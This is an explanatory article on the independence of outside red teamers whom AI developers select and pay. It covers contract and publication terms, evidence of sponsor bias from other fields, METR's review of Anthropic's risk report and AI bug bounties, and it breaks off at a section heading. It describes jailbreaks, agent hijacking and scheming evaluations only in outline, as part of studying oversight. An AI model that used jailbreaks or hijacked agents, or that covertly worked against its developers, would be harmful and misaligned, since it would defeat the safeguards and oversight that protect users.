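# Independence of external red teamers recruited and paid by AI developers

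## What external red teaming is and what independence means

External red teaming is the practice of having people from outside an AI company try to make its systems fail or cause harm, in order to find their weaknesses. These people may be individual experts, academic groups or specialised organisations. Most are invited by the company, which usually decides which system they see, what it pays them and what they may publish. The developer uses their findings to fix the system, while customers, regulators and the public take them as evidence that someone other than the seller has checked it. Independence matters mainly to that outside audience, because a developer can fix a flaw whoever reports it, but outsiders who read that the testers found nothing serious need to know how free they were to look for problems and speak about them. *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (Huo,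 2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI are expanding their work with outside evaluators while questions about the field's independence remain open.

### Red teaming, capability evaluation and audit

The term "red teaming" comes from American war games, in which a "red team" played the enemy against a "blue team". In computer security, it came to mean exercises in which skilled hackers attack a chosen network or building. CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, noted in 2025 that the term is used more loosely in AI. Typically, the testers learn what a model is not supposed to do and then try different prompting strategies until one makes the model do it. A successful attack proves that a weakness exists, but a report of "no serious findings" does not prove that there is none, and its value depends on how thoroughly the testers searched.

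The 2023 US executive order on AI, since revoked, described red teaming as structured testing, often "in collaboration with developers of AI". Developer cooperation was thus part of the official definition from early on. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) quotes this definition in describing how OpenAI has run such exercises since 2022.

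A capability evaluation measures what a model can do, such as how well it handles practical questions in virology. Its purpose is to find out how much the model could contribute to harm if its safeguards failed or were absent, while red teaming tests whether the safeguards hold. In practice the two overlap, since a tester may have to get past a model's refusals to measure its capabilities, and CSET observes that people often use the terms interchangeably.

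An audit compares a product or an organisation with a stated standard or claim. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) describes it as a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims, and calls for auditors of leading AI companies to have deep access to non-public information. If a model gives out dangerous laboratory instructions, red teamers might discover this, a capability evaluation would measure how much the instructions help a novice, and an audit would check whether the company then followed its own safety policy.

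### Who takes part

Leading developers include OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT and the GPT models; Anthropic, which makes Claude; and Google DeepMind, which makes Gemini. METR is a non-profit that measures, among other things, the length of tasks AI agents can complete on their own. Apollo Research looks for scheming, in which a model covertly works against its developers to pursue unintended goals. Transluce is a non-profit laboratory that builds tools for examining how models behave.

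Two government bodies do similar work. The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) describes independent evaluation as a snapshot of a system's capabilities and vulnerabilities. OpenAI worked with the American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), to look for security flaws in ChatGPT Agent, which carries out tasks on a user's behalf. The same testers recur from model to model. In questionnaire answers printed in the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses 02* (2025), OpenAI listed the American and British institutes, METR, Apollo Research and the security firm Pattern Labs as outside testers, and cited its report on the o3 model.

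### An engagement from invitation to system card

OpenAI has described its procedure in some detail and published excerpts from its contracts, so readers can follow an engagement from start to finish. Other companies' terms may differ. Brundage and colleagues found that developers usually grant non-public access through custom contracts whose terms the public rarely sees.

The developer's staff first model the threats that a new system might pose, choose the areas to test and look for people with matching expertise. Ahmad and colleagues report that these areas included the natural sciences, cybersecurity and power-seeking behaviour for GPT-4, while misleading images and bias mattered more for the image generator DALL-E 3. Invited experts can add to the list later, but the developer decides whom to invite and on what subject. If nobody at the company has thought of a risk, it may not invite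 anyone who would recognise that risk.

The developer then sets the fee and the terms of a confidentiality agreement, which the tester signs. In the contract excerpts that accompany OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025), confidential information includes the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement. Under that wording, a tester would need the company's permission to tell readers what restrictions applied. OpenAI offers all its outside assessors compensation, either as money or as credits for using its models. Some decline it, and the company states that no payment ever depends on the result.

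Ahmad and colleagues also compare the versions of a model that a company might give testers access to. An early version without safeguards shows the model's raw capabilities but not how safe the finished product will be. The version on sale shows how all the protections work together, but the public already has it. For GPT-5, OpenAI gave testers in biology and cybersecurity models both with and without safeguards, and let several organisations read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes out before answering.

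The developer also decides when testing happens. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that testers of o3 had received early checkpoints (versions saved during training) and launch candidates. But Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) reports that, across the field, outsiders until recently often tested only the final checkpoint, shortly before release. In September 2026, according to Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026), leading companies promised employee-like access for embedded evaluators, outsiders who work within a developer's offices and systems for a period.

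How much the developer controls the testing varies. Some red teamers get open-ended instructions, while others are given a specific domain, threat and format for presenting results. An organisation such as METR brings its own methods, but the developer still decides how broad the question is and which tools the testers get. For example, access through a programming interface (API) lets a tester automate attacks that would be slow to type into a chat window.

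External red teamers report their findings to the company first, usually in a format it chooses, with the prompt, the model's answer, a category, a severity rating and notes. OpenAI's staff then judge which examples breach an existing policy and whether to write a new one where none applies, so in effect the developer decides what counts as a flaw. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that outside testers and the company may disagree about what behaviour is acceptable.

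A tester who wants to publish must submit the text to OpenAI, which reviews it for confidentiality and factual accuracy before giving written approval. METR's report on GPT-5 and Apollo Research's report on the o1 model both appeared after such a review. The excerpts also treat the outputs of any unreleased model or version as confidential. This most restricts what testers can say without permission about early checkpoints, which they ask for because these reveal the most about a model's development.

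Finally, the developer publishes a system card with the model to report tests and safeguards. OpenAI writes that it includes outside findings there "where possible and relevant", which lets the company choose which findings to include and how to word them. Brundage and colleagues, who surveyed practice up to December 2025, found that some cards mentioned outside evaluators only in general terms and that others did not name them at all.

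### Five means of influence

OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) lists what the company decides in a campaign: the scope, the members of the team, the models they can use and the format of their final reports. A developer has five ways to influence what outsiders find and report, whether or not it intends to use them. Three come from these decisions: selection, scope and access, and publication. The other two are payment and the prospect of future work.

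This section draws mostly on Anderljung, Smith and colleagues (2023), *Towards Publicly Accountable Frontier LLMs*. They set out six requirements for outside scrutiny, abbreviated ASPIRE: access, a searching attitude (looking for unknown problems instead of working through a checklist), proportionality to the risk, independence, resources and expertise. They treat independence as a matter of degree, and argue that it requires the developer to give up some control over how testers are selected and paid, the scope and methods of the work, access, and what happens to the results. They also note that whoever controls access can in practice veto any scrutiny.

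Separating selection from payment is useful because an unpaid tester may still depend on the company's choice to let them in. Scope and access belong together because lacking the means to answer a question restricts a tester as much as being forbidden to ask it.

A tester who hopes to examine a developer's next model has a reason to avoid offending the developer over the current one, even if no one has promised or mentioned future work. Brundage and colleagues note that evaluators depend on companies' goodwill for access and sometimes for funding. Early access is also valuable in itself. Ahmad and colleagues worry that it gives red teamers an unfair advantage in research or business, and a company can withdraw that advantage.

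### First, second and third parties

In first-party testing, a company tests its own product. In a talk summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* (2024), Rumman Chowdhury of the non-profit Humane Intelligence complained that companies "write their own tests and they grade themselves". The terms for testing that involves outsiders are less consistent.

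*Outsider Oversight* (Raji, Xu and colleagues, 2022) explains that, in auditors' older usage, a second-party audit is a check by the other side of a contract, such as a public agency examining a product it is buying. A third-party audit is done by an ostensibly independent body engaged for the purpose. One of the paper's examples is a non-profit that Facebook itself engaged to assess the human rights impact of its entry into Myanmar. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead uses "second-party" to mean contracted and "third-party" to mean independent. *Pragmatic auditing* (2024) extends "second-party" to a different team within the same organisation.

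One example of external red teaming is METR testing an unreleased OpenAI model under a confidentiality agreement. OpenAI calls this kind of work "independent, trusted third party" evaluation, most recently in *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026). Under the definitions of Longpre and colleagues, it is second-party testing. Raji and colleagues might accept "third-party" but would not call it external oversight, a term they reserve for people with no employment or contractual tie to the company. If a law required "third-party testing" without defining it, contracted testers could satisfy the requirement under one definition but not another.

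Naming the tester's relationship to the developer is safer. A contracted tester is an outsider who works under an agreement with the developer, paid or unpaid. An uninvited researcher has no agreement beyond the ordinary terms of use. The broader term "evaluator" covers anyone, independent or not, who measures what a model can do or tends to do, or who reviews a developer's evidence about it.

### Independence in fact and in appearance

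A tester is independent in fact if their judgement is free from influence, and independent in appearance if they have no ties that would make a reasonable reader doubt that judgement. Readers need independence in appearance because they can see a fee or a contract but not the tester's reasoning. A conflict of interest is a tie that gives a tester cause, conscious or not, to prefer one finding over another.

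Ahmad and colleagues refer to both ideas when they write that external testers strengthen trust by reducing "real or perceived conflicts of interest". That is probably right compared with testing by employees. But when a company selects and pays outsiders, it replaces the employment tie with a new financial one, which the white paper does not examine.

Evaluators can also appear less independent for reasons unrelated to the developer's money. Curi (2026), in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops*, reported that critics had attacked some evaluators for their closeness to effective altruism, a philanthropic movement with a strong interest in the dangers of AI. The critics presumably suspect that these evaluators will exaggerate risks, whereas a fee from the developer raises the suspicion that an evaluator will understate them. Longpre and colleagues describe third-party evaluators as free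 of conflicts of interest, which is a little generous, since an uninvited researcher with no contract may still build a reputation on a dramatic result.

Competence is separate from independence. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) sells no facial recognition software, yet Raji and colleagues recount that it tested such software regularly for years without measuring differences between demographic groups. When NIST did measure them, it found that some systems misidentified Asian and African American people up to 100 times as often as white men. Conversely, OpenAI and Anthropic have assessed the safety of each other's models. Few outsiders could be better qualified to do this, but the two companies are direct competitors.

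How much these distinctions matter depends on the terms of the work. If a developer pays a tester but lets them publish anything, the fee gives readers a reason for doubt, though it does not show that the tester's judgement was biased. Readers can see the whole report, and others can try to repeat the tests. It is harder to check whether the tester avoided an awkward question.

A tester who takes no money may still need the company's permission to publish. Some of OpenAI's assessors decline payment, and the company describes its review of publications as covering third-party assessments in general. Such a tester looks more independent than a paid one and may have judged with complete freedom, but the public record can still mislead. If a developer approves favourable reports more readily than unfavourable ones, the published findings will be skewed towards the favourable even if every tester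 was honest. A developer might never have to refuse anything, because a tester who expects an objection may soften the text beforehand. Control over publication seems a more serious restriction than payment, and a statement such as "we received no payment" does not reveal it.

An unpaid researcher who works without the developer's permission is freer than one whom the developer pays or invites, but can test only the public product. If the product refuses a dangerous request, the researcher often cannot tell whether the model lacks the knowledge or a safeguard has worked. The researcher also cannot test versions that the company uses only internally. *A Framework for Assurance Audits of Algorithmic Systems* (2024) does not count testing without adequate access as an audit, though it credits such work with bringing flaws to public attention. When the researcher does find a flaw, the result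 can be strong evidence, because other users can try to reproduce it while the product stays unchanged. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes, however, that researchers who probe models risk losing their access or facing legal threats, which is why some scholars want a safe harbour, a promise or law that protects research done in good faith.

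## Whether choosing and paying the tester biases the findings

The case for doubting findings that a developer has commissioned rests on incentives and does not require anyone to be dishonest. The developer decides who tests its next model, and testers value that further work or the access that comes with it. Testers must use judgement in deciding how hard to search, what counts as serious and how to word the result, and readers cannot check what they did. If all this is true, published findings will on average be milder than the same testers would have made them if nothing had depended on the developer's goodwill.

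### How well the premises hold

Few people dispute that developers choose their testers. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026) write in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* that the leading companies also largely control how the results are interpreted. Dropping a well-known tester may still harm a company, since customers and journalists can ask why.

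How much testers care about being asked back depends on who they are. A chemist who spends a few paid days on one model and then returns to a university post has little to lose, while an organisation whose research requires unreleased models has far more. When a tester works repeatedly with the same developer, both have reason to protect the relationship. For example, METR carried out a pilot review for Anthropic in 2025, then in March 2026 published a review of the company's report on the risk of sabotage by its model Claude Opus 4.6 (METR, 2026).

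Testers have a lot of room for judgement. Red teamers often report an attack success rate, the share of attempts that make a model misbehave. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue in *Comparison requires valid measurement* that many conclusions drawn from these rates compare unlike things or rest on measurements of low validity. Surveys cited in *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* found that auditors lack shared standards and tools. Without an agreed number of attempts or definition of success, two careful testers can report different figures for the same model. A tester who demonstrates one working attack has less room for interpretation, but still has to decide whether to keep looking for a second.

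Readers can check a result only if they have access to what the tester examined. Anyone can retry an attack on a product on sale, but not on an unreleased version, and outsiders cannot inspect a company's internal documents. Sometimes the tester cannot check everything either. After its 2025 pilot, METR wrote that it had to assume good faith behind many of Anthropic's answers, and that its own practices "would not be robust to a developer trying to game the review".

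The argument also leaves out developers' desire to find flaws before attackers do, which gives them a reason to hire tough testers and listen to them in private. Any bias is therefore more likely in the findings that reach the public than in those that reach the company's engineers.

### Softening, unconscious bias and selection

Findings could come to lean towards the developer in three ways, and they call for different remedies.

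A tester may deliberately soften a report by calling a serious flaw moderate or by ending the search early to avoid finding something unwelcome. The threat of exposure or punishment can deter this.

An unconsciously biased tester sincerely believes the milder verdict. Penalties are much less effective against this kind of bias, because people cannot easily correct a bias they do not know they have.

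Selection can produce the same bias even if every tester reports what they think. Some honest testers need less evidence than others to judge a system safe. If the developer invites the lenient ones back, or if stricter ones decline to work on its terms, the published findings will become milder over time. Investigating individual testers would reveal no misconduct, so detecting the effect would require comparing the testers the developer kept with those it passed over.

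### What a lean does to a clean report

This example uses invented rates to show why a tester's dependence on the developer matters to readers. Suppose that 20% of releases have a serious flaw and that testers never raise a false alarm. One tester reports 80% of the serious flaws. Another reports only 50% because of dependence on the developer, however that dependence arises.

| Out of 1,000 releases | Tester reports 80% of flaws | Tester reports 50% of flaws |
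|---|---|---|
| Releases with a serious flaw | 200 | 200 |
| Flaws reported | 160 | 100 |
| Flaws missed or left out | 40 | 100 |
| Sound releases, all with clean reports | 800 | 800 |
| All clean reports | 840 | 900 |
| Chance of a flaw after a clean report | 40 / 840 = 4.8% | 100 / 900 = 11.1% |

In general, if *p* is the share of releases with a flaw and *r* is the share of flaws that the tester reports, the chance of a flaw after a clean report is *p*(1 − *r*) / [*p*(1 − *r*) + (1 − *p*)]. If a tester never reported anything, that chance would stay at the original 20%. The dependent tester's clean report still cuts the risk from 20% to 11.1%, but this is more than twice the risk a reader would infer from the better tester's rate.

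A reader who knew what share of flaws a tester reports could adjust for it, but in practice the two clean reports look the same. The 50% rate also may not describe any individual tester. A developer would get the same average if half its testers reported 80% of flaws and the other half reported 20%.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The closest thing to a direct test of the argument comes from environmental regulation. Since 1996 the Indian state of Gujarat has required certain heavily polluting plants to commission a yearly audit. The plant chooses and pays the auditor, who measures its emissions and reports to the plant and the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year randomised trial of 473 plants, conducted with the regulator.

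About half the plants kept the existing arrangement. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a flat fee from a central pool, and had engineers from independent colleges remeasure a random fifth of the readings. In the second year, the researchers also paid more to auditors whose figures came closest to the engineers'.

Under the old arrangement, 29% of audit readings falsely showed a pollutant within the legal limit. For suspended particulate matter, a form of air pollution, auditors reported that 93% of plants complied and placed 73% in a narrow band just below the limit. The engineers found 59% of plants above the limit and only 19% in that band.

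The new arrangement cut false reports of compliance by about 80%. Some audit firms worked under both arrangements at the same time and reported more pollution at the plants that had not chosen them, so the improvement did not come simply from recruiting more honest auditors. Plants responded by reducing their emissions by an average of 0.21 standard deviations.

The trial cannot show which of the four changes mattered most. Duflo and colleagues think the changes depended on one another. With checks but no random assignment, an auditor who hoped for more work would still gain from a reputation for leniency. Random assignment would achieve little if the fee did not cover the cost of taking measurements. Plants under the old arrangement paid about 24,000 rupees on average, while a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost about 40,000, so some auditors had probably skipped measurements altogether.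 The trial's flat fee was 45,000 rupees. Reported pollution also jumped when the accuracy bonus began, which suggests the bonus had an effect of its own, though the researchers did not randomise its timing. Taking payment out of the audited company's hands might have had much less effect by itself.

The lesson for AI is that the same professionals can report differently once the client stops choosing them and somebody checks their work. The size of the effect probably does not carry over to AI. Gujarat's auditors measured known quantities against a legal limit, and dozens of firms competed on price to supply a document that the law required. The regulator, the auditors and the plants all told the researchers beforehand that the system produced unreliable information. AI evaluation organisations, by contrast, are few, and several publish their methods and results under their own names.

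In Gujarat, the researchers exposed the false readings by having a second engineer sample the same chimney a week or two later. Few AI evaluations get a comparable check, so an equally large bias could go unnoticed.

### Drug trials sponsored by the manufacturer

Medicine has a much larger body of evidence, most of it observational. Cochrane's *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (2017) reviewed 75 papers that compared company-sponsored studies of drugs and medical devices with studies funded in other ways. Sponsored studies reported favourable efficacy results 1.27 times as often (95% confidence interval 1.17 to 1.37) and favourable conclusions 1.34 times as often (1.19 to 1.51). The reviewers rated the quality of the evidence as moderate for efficacy results and low for conclusions. The data on harms were too limited to support any conclusion.

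The conclusions of sponsored studies also matched their own data less often than those of other studies, which suggests that some of the bias lies in how the conclusions are worded. Sponsored studies did no worse on the standard checks of method, and they did better at blinding, which means keeping participants or researchers from knowing who receives which treatment. An AI evaluation could likewise pass a checklist of good practice and still favour the company that commissioned it.

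A correlation of this kind could arise without bias if companies sponsor trials of better drugs. *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy* (Oostrom, 2024) addresses this by comparing trials that tested the same psychiatric drugs against the same rivals under different sponsors. Wyeth's antidepressant Effexor outperformed Prozac in 12 of the 14 trials funded solely by Wyeth, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across the whole sample, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial.

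Most of that gap arose because trials that favoured the sponsor's drug were more likely to be published. Differences in dosage, length or choice of patients explained little of it. The gap was smaller after 2005, when leading medical journals began to require researchers to register trials in advance.

The percentages do not apply to external red teaming, because drug companies often run the trials they sponsor, which makes those trials more like a developer's own testing. The publication mechanism applies more easily to AI. A developer could produce the same gap if testers need its approval before they publish, as OpenAI's testers do.

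### Bias without intent

*Conflict of interest and the intrusion of bias* (Moore, Tanlu and Bazerman, 2010) examined whether people notice how a client's interests affect their judgement. In the study, 139 professional auditors from one of the four largest accounting firms reviewed five deliberately ambiguous cases. Half were told to imagine that the company under audit had hired them, and half that an outside investor had. The first group approved the company's accounting 29% of the time and the second 21%. The difference is modest, but the two groups' instructions differed by only a single line in a hypothetical exercise.

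In a second experiment, members of the public acted as agents for the buyer or the seller of a fictional company. After advising their clients, the agents privately gave the researchers their own valuation and could earn extra money if it came close to an impartial panel's. The panel valued the company at $14 million, sellers' agents at $17.6 million on average, and buyers' agents at $9.8 million. The agents had a financial reason to be neutral, so they presumably believed their own figures. On average, they thought their role had shifted their valuation by less than $1 million. Moore, Tetlock and colleagues (2006), in *Conflicts of Interest and the Case of Auditor Independence*, had earlier called this process "moral seduction", in which professionals fail to notice how far a conflict of interest has compromised them.

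In the second experiment, some agents received a fixed fee, some received a share of their client's gains, and others could hope for future business from the client. The type of incentive had no significant effect on the agents' private valuations, whereas working for one side did, which complicates the argument about further work. The sample was small, with 56 agents spread over six conditions, and unlike AI evaluators, the agents began as open advocates. But if testers behave the same way, a promise like OpenAI's that no payment depends on the result would not remove the bias.

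Expert witnesses are a closer parallel, since courts expect them to be impartial. In *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), Murrie and colleagues paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to assess the same offenders from the same files, leading some to believe they were working for the prosecution and others for the defence. The prosecution group gave higher risk scores, by up to 0.85 standard deviations according to Neal's *Are Forensic Experts Already Biased before Adversarial Legal Parties Hire Them?* (2016). The gap was much larger on the more subjective of the two scoring tools, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* reports. *The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* suggests that feeling part of a team and dwelling on evidence that suits it may both contribute.

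If the same pattern holds in AI, an automatically scored test would be less open to bias than an overall judgment that a risk is "low". Developers and regulators often want the overall judgment.

In Neal's own study of 206 forensic psychologists in places with the death penalty, 18 would take capital cases from the defence but not from the prosecution, and these 18 opposed the death penalty most strongly on average. Another 42 would not take capital cases from anyone, and nobody would work only for the prosecution. So the experts had partly sorted themselves by opinion before any lawyer chose among them. Similarly, people who object to a developer's terms, or to its whole enterprise, may never apply to test its models.

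Some contrary evidence comes from *Can expertise mitigate auditors’ unintentional biases?*, which describes a laboratory experiment with European auditors in which expertise reduced unconscious bias in judging whether a company could stay in business. AI evaluation is young, and few people have long experience of it, so it is hard to say how much expertise currently protects against bias.

### Reputation and testers' own motives

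One reply is that testers have a reputation to protect. If an evaluator gave a clean report and a public disaster followed, it would lose the trust that made its reports worth commissioning. This does restrain testers, though it restrains an organisation that publishes under its own name more than an anonymous member of a red team.

Reputation keeps testers honest only if mistakes come to light and the people who notice them influence who gets hired. In Gujarat, auditors of polluting plants risked losing their licences for false reports, yet a reputation for leniency still brought them business. AI evaluators also depend on the opinion of researchers, governments and donors, who value strictness more than a polluting plant does. Flaws in released models often come to light because millions of people use them, but a misjudgement about a company's internal procedures might never be discovered.

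Another reply is that many testers took up the work because they fear what AI might do. An alarming discovery would raise their standing, and some critics suspect them of exaggerating. These motives may well offset the wish to keep the developer's goodwill, but opposing biases do not make findings accurate. If the better tester in the invented example also raised false alarms about 10% of sound releases, that would add 80 mistaken warnings to the 160 correct ones, and only two in three warnings would be right. The developer can also decline to invite testers it considers alarmist, which limits how far their motives can affect the published findings.

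### METR's review of Anthropic's risk report

Contracted testers do publish adverse findings. In February 2026 Anthropic argued in a risk report that there was very little risk of catastrophe from Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, automating research and development. In May METR published a review of that part of the report and concluded that the evidence did not adequately support the claim.

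According to METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, most of Anthropic's tests of autonomy had become too easy for Opus 4.6, so the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees. The key question was whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months, given modest improvements to the tools around it. The lowest available answer was "Unlikely", defined as a chance below 50%, so an employee who thought the chance was 40% would have given the same answer as one who thought it was zero.

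Anthropic reported that none of the 16 survey participants believed the model met the threshold. Five had at first answered differently, and Anthropic staff followed up with them before reporting the result. One of the five had never directly answered the question. METR thought that the survey's title and framing might have nudged people towards low estimates, and that following up only with those who gave worrying answers could have done the same, though it saw no sign of strong pressure in this case. It also objected that Anthropic's argument missed the possibility that AI could speed up research dangerously without automating all of it.

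METR nevertheless agreed that the risk was very low. It relied on evidence outside Anthropic's report, including its own tests and the lack of credible accounts, after months of public use, that the model had automated a dangerous field. METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone.

The case shows that a reviewer who depends on a developer for access can still criticise it in public. METR named specific errors in an important company document. It also published two versions of the review, one of Anthropic's text as it stood and one allowing for corrections the company was expected to make, so readers can see which criticisms METR dropped in the second and why. Anthropic did not end the relationship, and METR published further reviews of the company's work in October and November.

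An adverse report does not refute the argument about bias, partly because that argument concerns a tendency. In the invented example, the dependent tester still reports half of all serious flaws, while the more candid tester reports 80%. The candid tester is therefore only 1.6 times as likely to issue an adverse report on a flawed release. A reader who began with even odds between the two would, after one such report, see about a 62% chance that it came from the candid tester. Several such reports would shift the odds much further, provided the reader also knew when the tester had stayed silent.

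The terms of the review make those occasions hard to count. METR had signed a confidentiality agreement, and Anthropic reviewed the text before publication. Anthropic removed nothing, but it held a general right to veto the whole review. It let METR say publicly throughout that a review was under way, so a veto would probably have attracted notice. Where a developer holds the same right and the review's existence is secret, outsiders would see only the reviews the developer allowed.

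The criticism was also fairly easy for a company to accept. METR faulted the reasoning but endorsed the conclusion, and it rated its main objections "significant", one grade below "critical". It gave its reasons, and nothing in the review suggests that it softened the grade. A harder test would be a review that found the risk itself unacceptable shortly before a release. Anthropic may also be unusual in inviting this kind of scrutiny, and if so, its conduct is weak evidence about developers that don't invite it. METR wrote that it aims to let the company redact future reviews but not to give it a general veto over them.

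## Individual red teamers and bug bounties

METR could criticise Anthropic in public partly because it is an organisation with its own staff, methods and reputation. Developers also rely on individual testers, who have less bargaining power. They invite some testers to examine a particular model and pay them the same fee for their time whether or not the model fails. They pay others through bug bounties, which are standing offers of money for each qualifying flaw reported under the developer's rules, so a tester who finds nothing usually earns nothing.

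### How OpenAI recruits and instructs red teamers

OpenAI used to look for outside testers before each major release. In 2023 it set up the Red Teaming Network, a standing pool of experts it can call on at various stages of a model's development. OpenAI expected some members to contribute as little as five to ten hours a year, and described the network as a complement to third-party audits.

Joining the network does not guarantee any work. AI Pressroom's *OpenAI Red Teaming Network* reproduces the company's answers to applicants, in which OpenAI says it picks members for each project by "right fit", tries to bring new perspectives into later campaigns, and pays members for their time. Members sign a confidentiality agreement. The Decoder's *OpenAI launches red teaming network to root out AI risks* notes that they may still publish their own research in principle, but their involvement is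 confidential, according to Maginative's *OpenAI Invites Domain Experts to Join New Red Teaming Network*. A professor who comments publicly on OpenAI's safety record could therefore belong to the network without readers knowing.

OpenAI recruited more than 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o, released in 2024. No single tester in a group that size has much leverage, because the company can lose one without losing much coverage, and its own staff combine everyone's findings into one account.

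Ahmad and colleagues write that the right mix of testers depends on the system, and may vary by profession, education, gender, age, location and language. Testers' instructions can describe the model's known limitations, its existing safeguards and the risks that matter most to the company. The interface also affects what testers find. A chat window like ChatGPT's encourages free exploration, while a data-labelling screen guides testers through specific tasks and produces tidier data.

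Ahmad and colleagues warn that findings from an early version of a model may no longer be "actionable" once the company has changed the model or added safeguards. This is a fair engineering point, but it also lets a developer set aside a serious finding as obsolete. Unless the tester can try the later version, nobody outside the company can confirm that the problem is gone.

Developers turn some red teamers' findings into automated tests. When red teamers explored DALL-E 3 without a fixed list of tasks, they found gaps in how it handled misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI chose some of these areas and had GPT-4 write many more prompts like the testers' own. A classifier, also built on GPT-4, then checked whether the system refused each request or rewrote it safely. This turned a few hours of human work into a test that the company could easily repeat on later versions.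 The company's staff decided which findings to develop into tests and what counted as a correct response.

### Whether outsiders reduce conflicts of interest

Ahmad and colleagues offer little evidence for their claim that outsiders reduce real or perceived conflicts of interest. They do not compare what outsiders reported with what employees reported, or with what OpenAI later published. Their examples mostly support other benefits of external red teaming, such as specialist knowledge and the discovery of new risks. Red teamers found, for instance, that GPT-4o sometimes replied in an imitation of the user's voice. OpenAI built safeguards against this and disclosed the problem, though it was an awkward one for the company. The outsiders were useful here, but an employee who had heard the imitation would have had much the same reason to report it.

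The claim about real conflicts is plausible for someone with a secure job elsewhere. At an assumed rate of $200 an hour, ten hours of red teaming a year would pay $2,000, far less than an employee's salary and shares. Early access may matter more to such a person than the fee.

The claim about perceived conflicts is weaker, because readers cannot judge undisclosed ties. Ahmad and colleagues suggest that developers might disclose which versions people tested and when, the subjects they covered, the testers' backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. The list omits what the testers earned, how many had worked for the company before, and which of their findings the company rejected. Publishing those facts would address suspicion better than calling the testers independent. Ahmad and colleagues conclude that red teaming needs "externally specified thresholds" and some form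 of accountability for the risks it uncovers.

### Pressure to let the defenders win

Ren, Cheon and Li (2025), in *Organization Matters*, interviewed 17 people involved in red teaming at different organisations in China, including company employees, university researchers and product managers. Two were outsourced testers, whose position is closest to that of the outsiders discussed here. Both described pressure to go easy on the "blue team", the people defending the system.

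One recalled that on the fifth day of an exercise, his boss hinted that the blue team needed to win to avoid trouble later. The other was testing weather prediction software. Managers were pleased with his early results, which they thought they could use to promote the product on social media. When the testing exposed a weakness in the system's basic design that the defenders could not fix, the managers became furious and ordered a stop to the attacks. He said these managers also wanted the blue team to win.

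Two interviews cannot show how common such pressure is, especially since the researchers found some participants through others they had already interviewed. The exercises also pitted attackers against defenders more directly than most chatbot testing does. But the accounts give a concrete example of one of the routes to bias described earlier. People above these testers told them to soften their findings; the testers did not do it on their own initiative in the hope of more work. In the first case, the instruction was a hint that would leave no trace in a contract or final report.

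Timing probably made the pressure worse. Eleven participants said red teaming began only after the software had been built, and four said it sometimes happened just before release. By then a design flaw is expensive to fix, so managers have more reason to resent whoever finds it. Rank also matters, as in one government project where six junior red teamers faced seventeen senior engineers.

The instructions could also be very narrow. An outside expert who tested a government chatbot received a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms and wrote prompts to see whether the chatbot would repeat those terms. He could have done this honestly and thoroughly without learning anything about harms missing from the list.

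One of Ren and colleagues' participants thought that red teamers who know how their colleagues trained a model tend to attack it in predictable ways, and so become less creative. If he is right, an outsider may find more than an employee, even if both are equally willing to report what they find.

### What current bounties pay for

Computer security has long used bounties, but AI developers were slow to offer them for flaws in how their models behave. Michael Sellitto of Anthropic told Axios (*Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*, 2024) that many developers' programmes had specifically excluded jailbreaks, inputs that get a model past its safeguards. In August 2024 Anthropic offered invited testers up to $15,000 for a new "universal" jailbreak, one that works across many forbidden requests. A failure that testers could not repeat would not qualify, even if the model revealed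 someone's credit card details.

Developers now run separate programmes for different kinds of flaw. OpenAI (2026) opened a public Safety Bug Bounty in March. It covers agents that attackers can hijack or that take harmful actions, leaks of OpenAI's proprietary information, and weaknesses in its account controls. A hijacking must work at least half the time to qualify. Jailbreaks are out of scope, though OpenAI may pay for other flaws case by case if they lead directly to user harm and have a discrete fix. According to Briefly's *OpenAI Launches Bug Bounty Program for Abuse and Safety Risks*, the top reward is $7,500 and the submitted report must recommend clear steps or mitigations.

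OpenAI deals with biological risks in a private programme, which pays much more. For GPT-5, OpenAI (2025) offered $25,000 for the first single prompt that got the model to answer all ten test questions, and $10,000 to the first team that managed it with several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) cut the questions to five and kept the $25,000 prize, but it promised no fixed sum for using several prompts, only smaller, discretionary awards for partial success. In July OpenAI (2026) made the programme permanent and raised the main prize to $50,000. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience, and those OpenAI accepts must sign a confidentiality agreement.

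Focusing on a single prompt makes sense if the aim is to find the most general weaknesses, which many attackers could reuse. But someone who needed five prompts to get five dangerous answers would get the same information. Under the 2026 terms, OpenAI could choose whether to pay a tester who demonstrated this.

Anthropic's terms make a similar division. Its public programme pays for flaws in infrastructure and code, and its May 2026 policy excludes jailbreaks and harmful output. The policy gives an email address for reporting these but promises no reward. The company has used private programmes for universal jailbreaks. One, described in *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025), offered invited testers up to $25,000 for breaking safeguards on information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. In mid-2026 the company also began accepting reports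 of jailbreaks that unlock the hacking abilities of its model Claude Fable 5.

### Two contests at Anthropic

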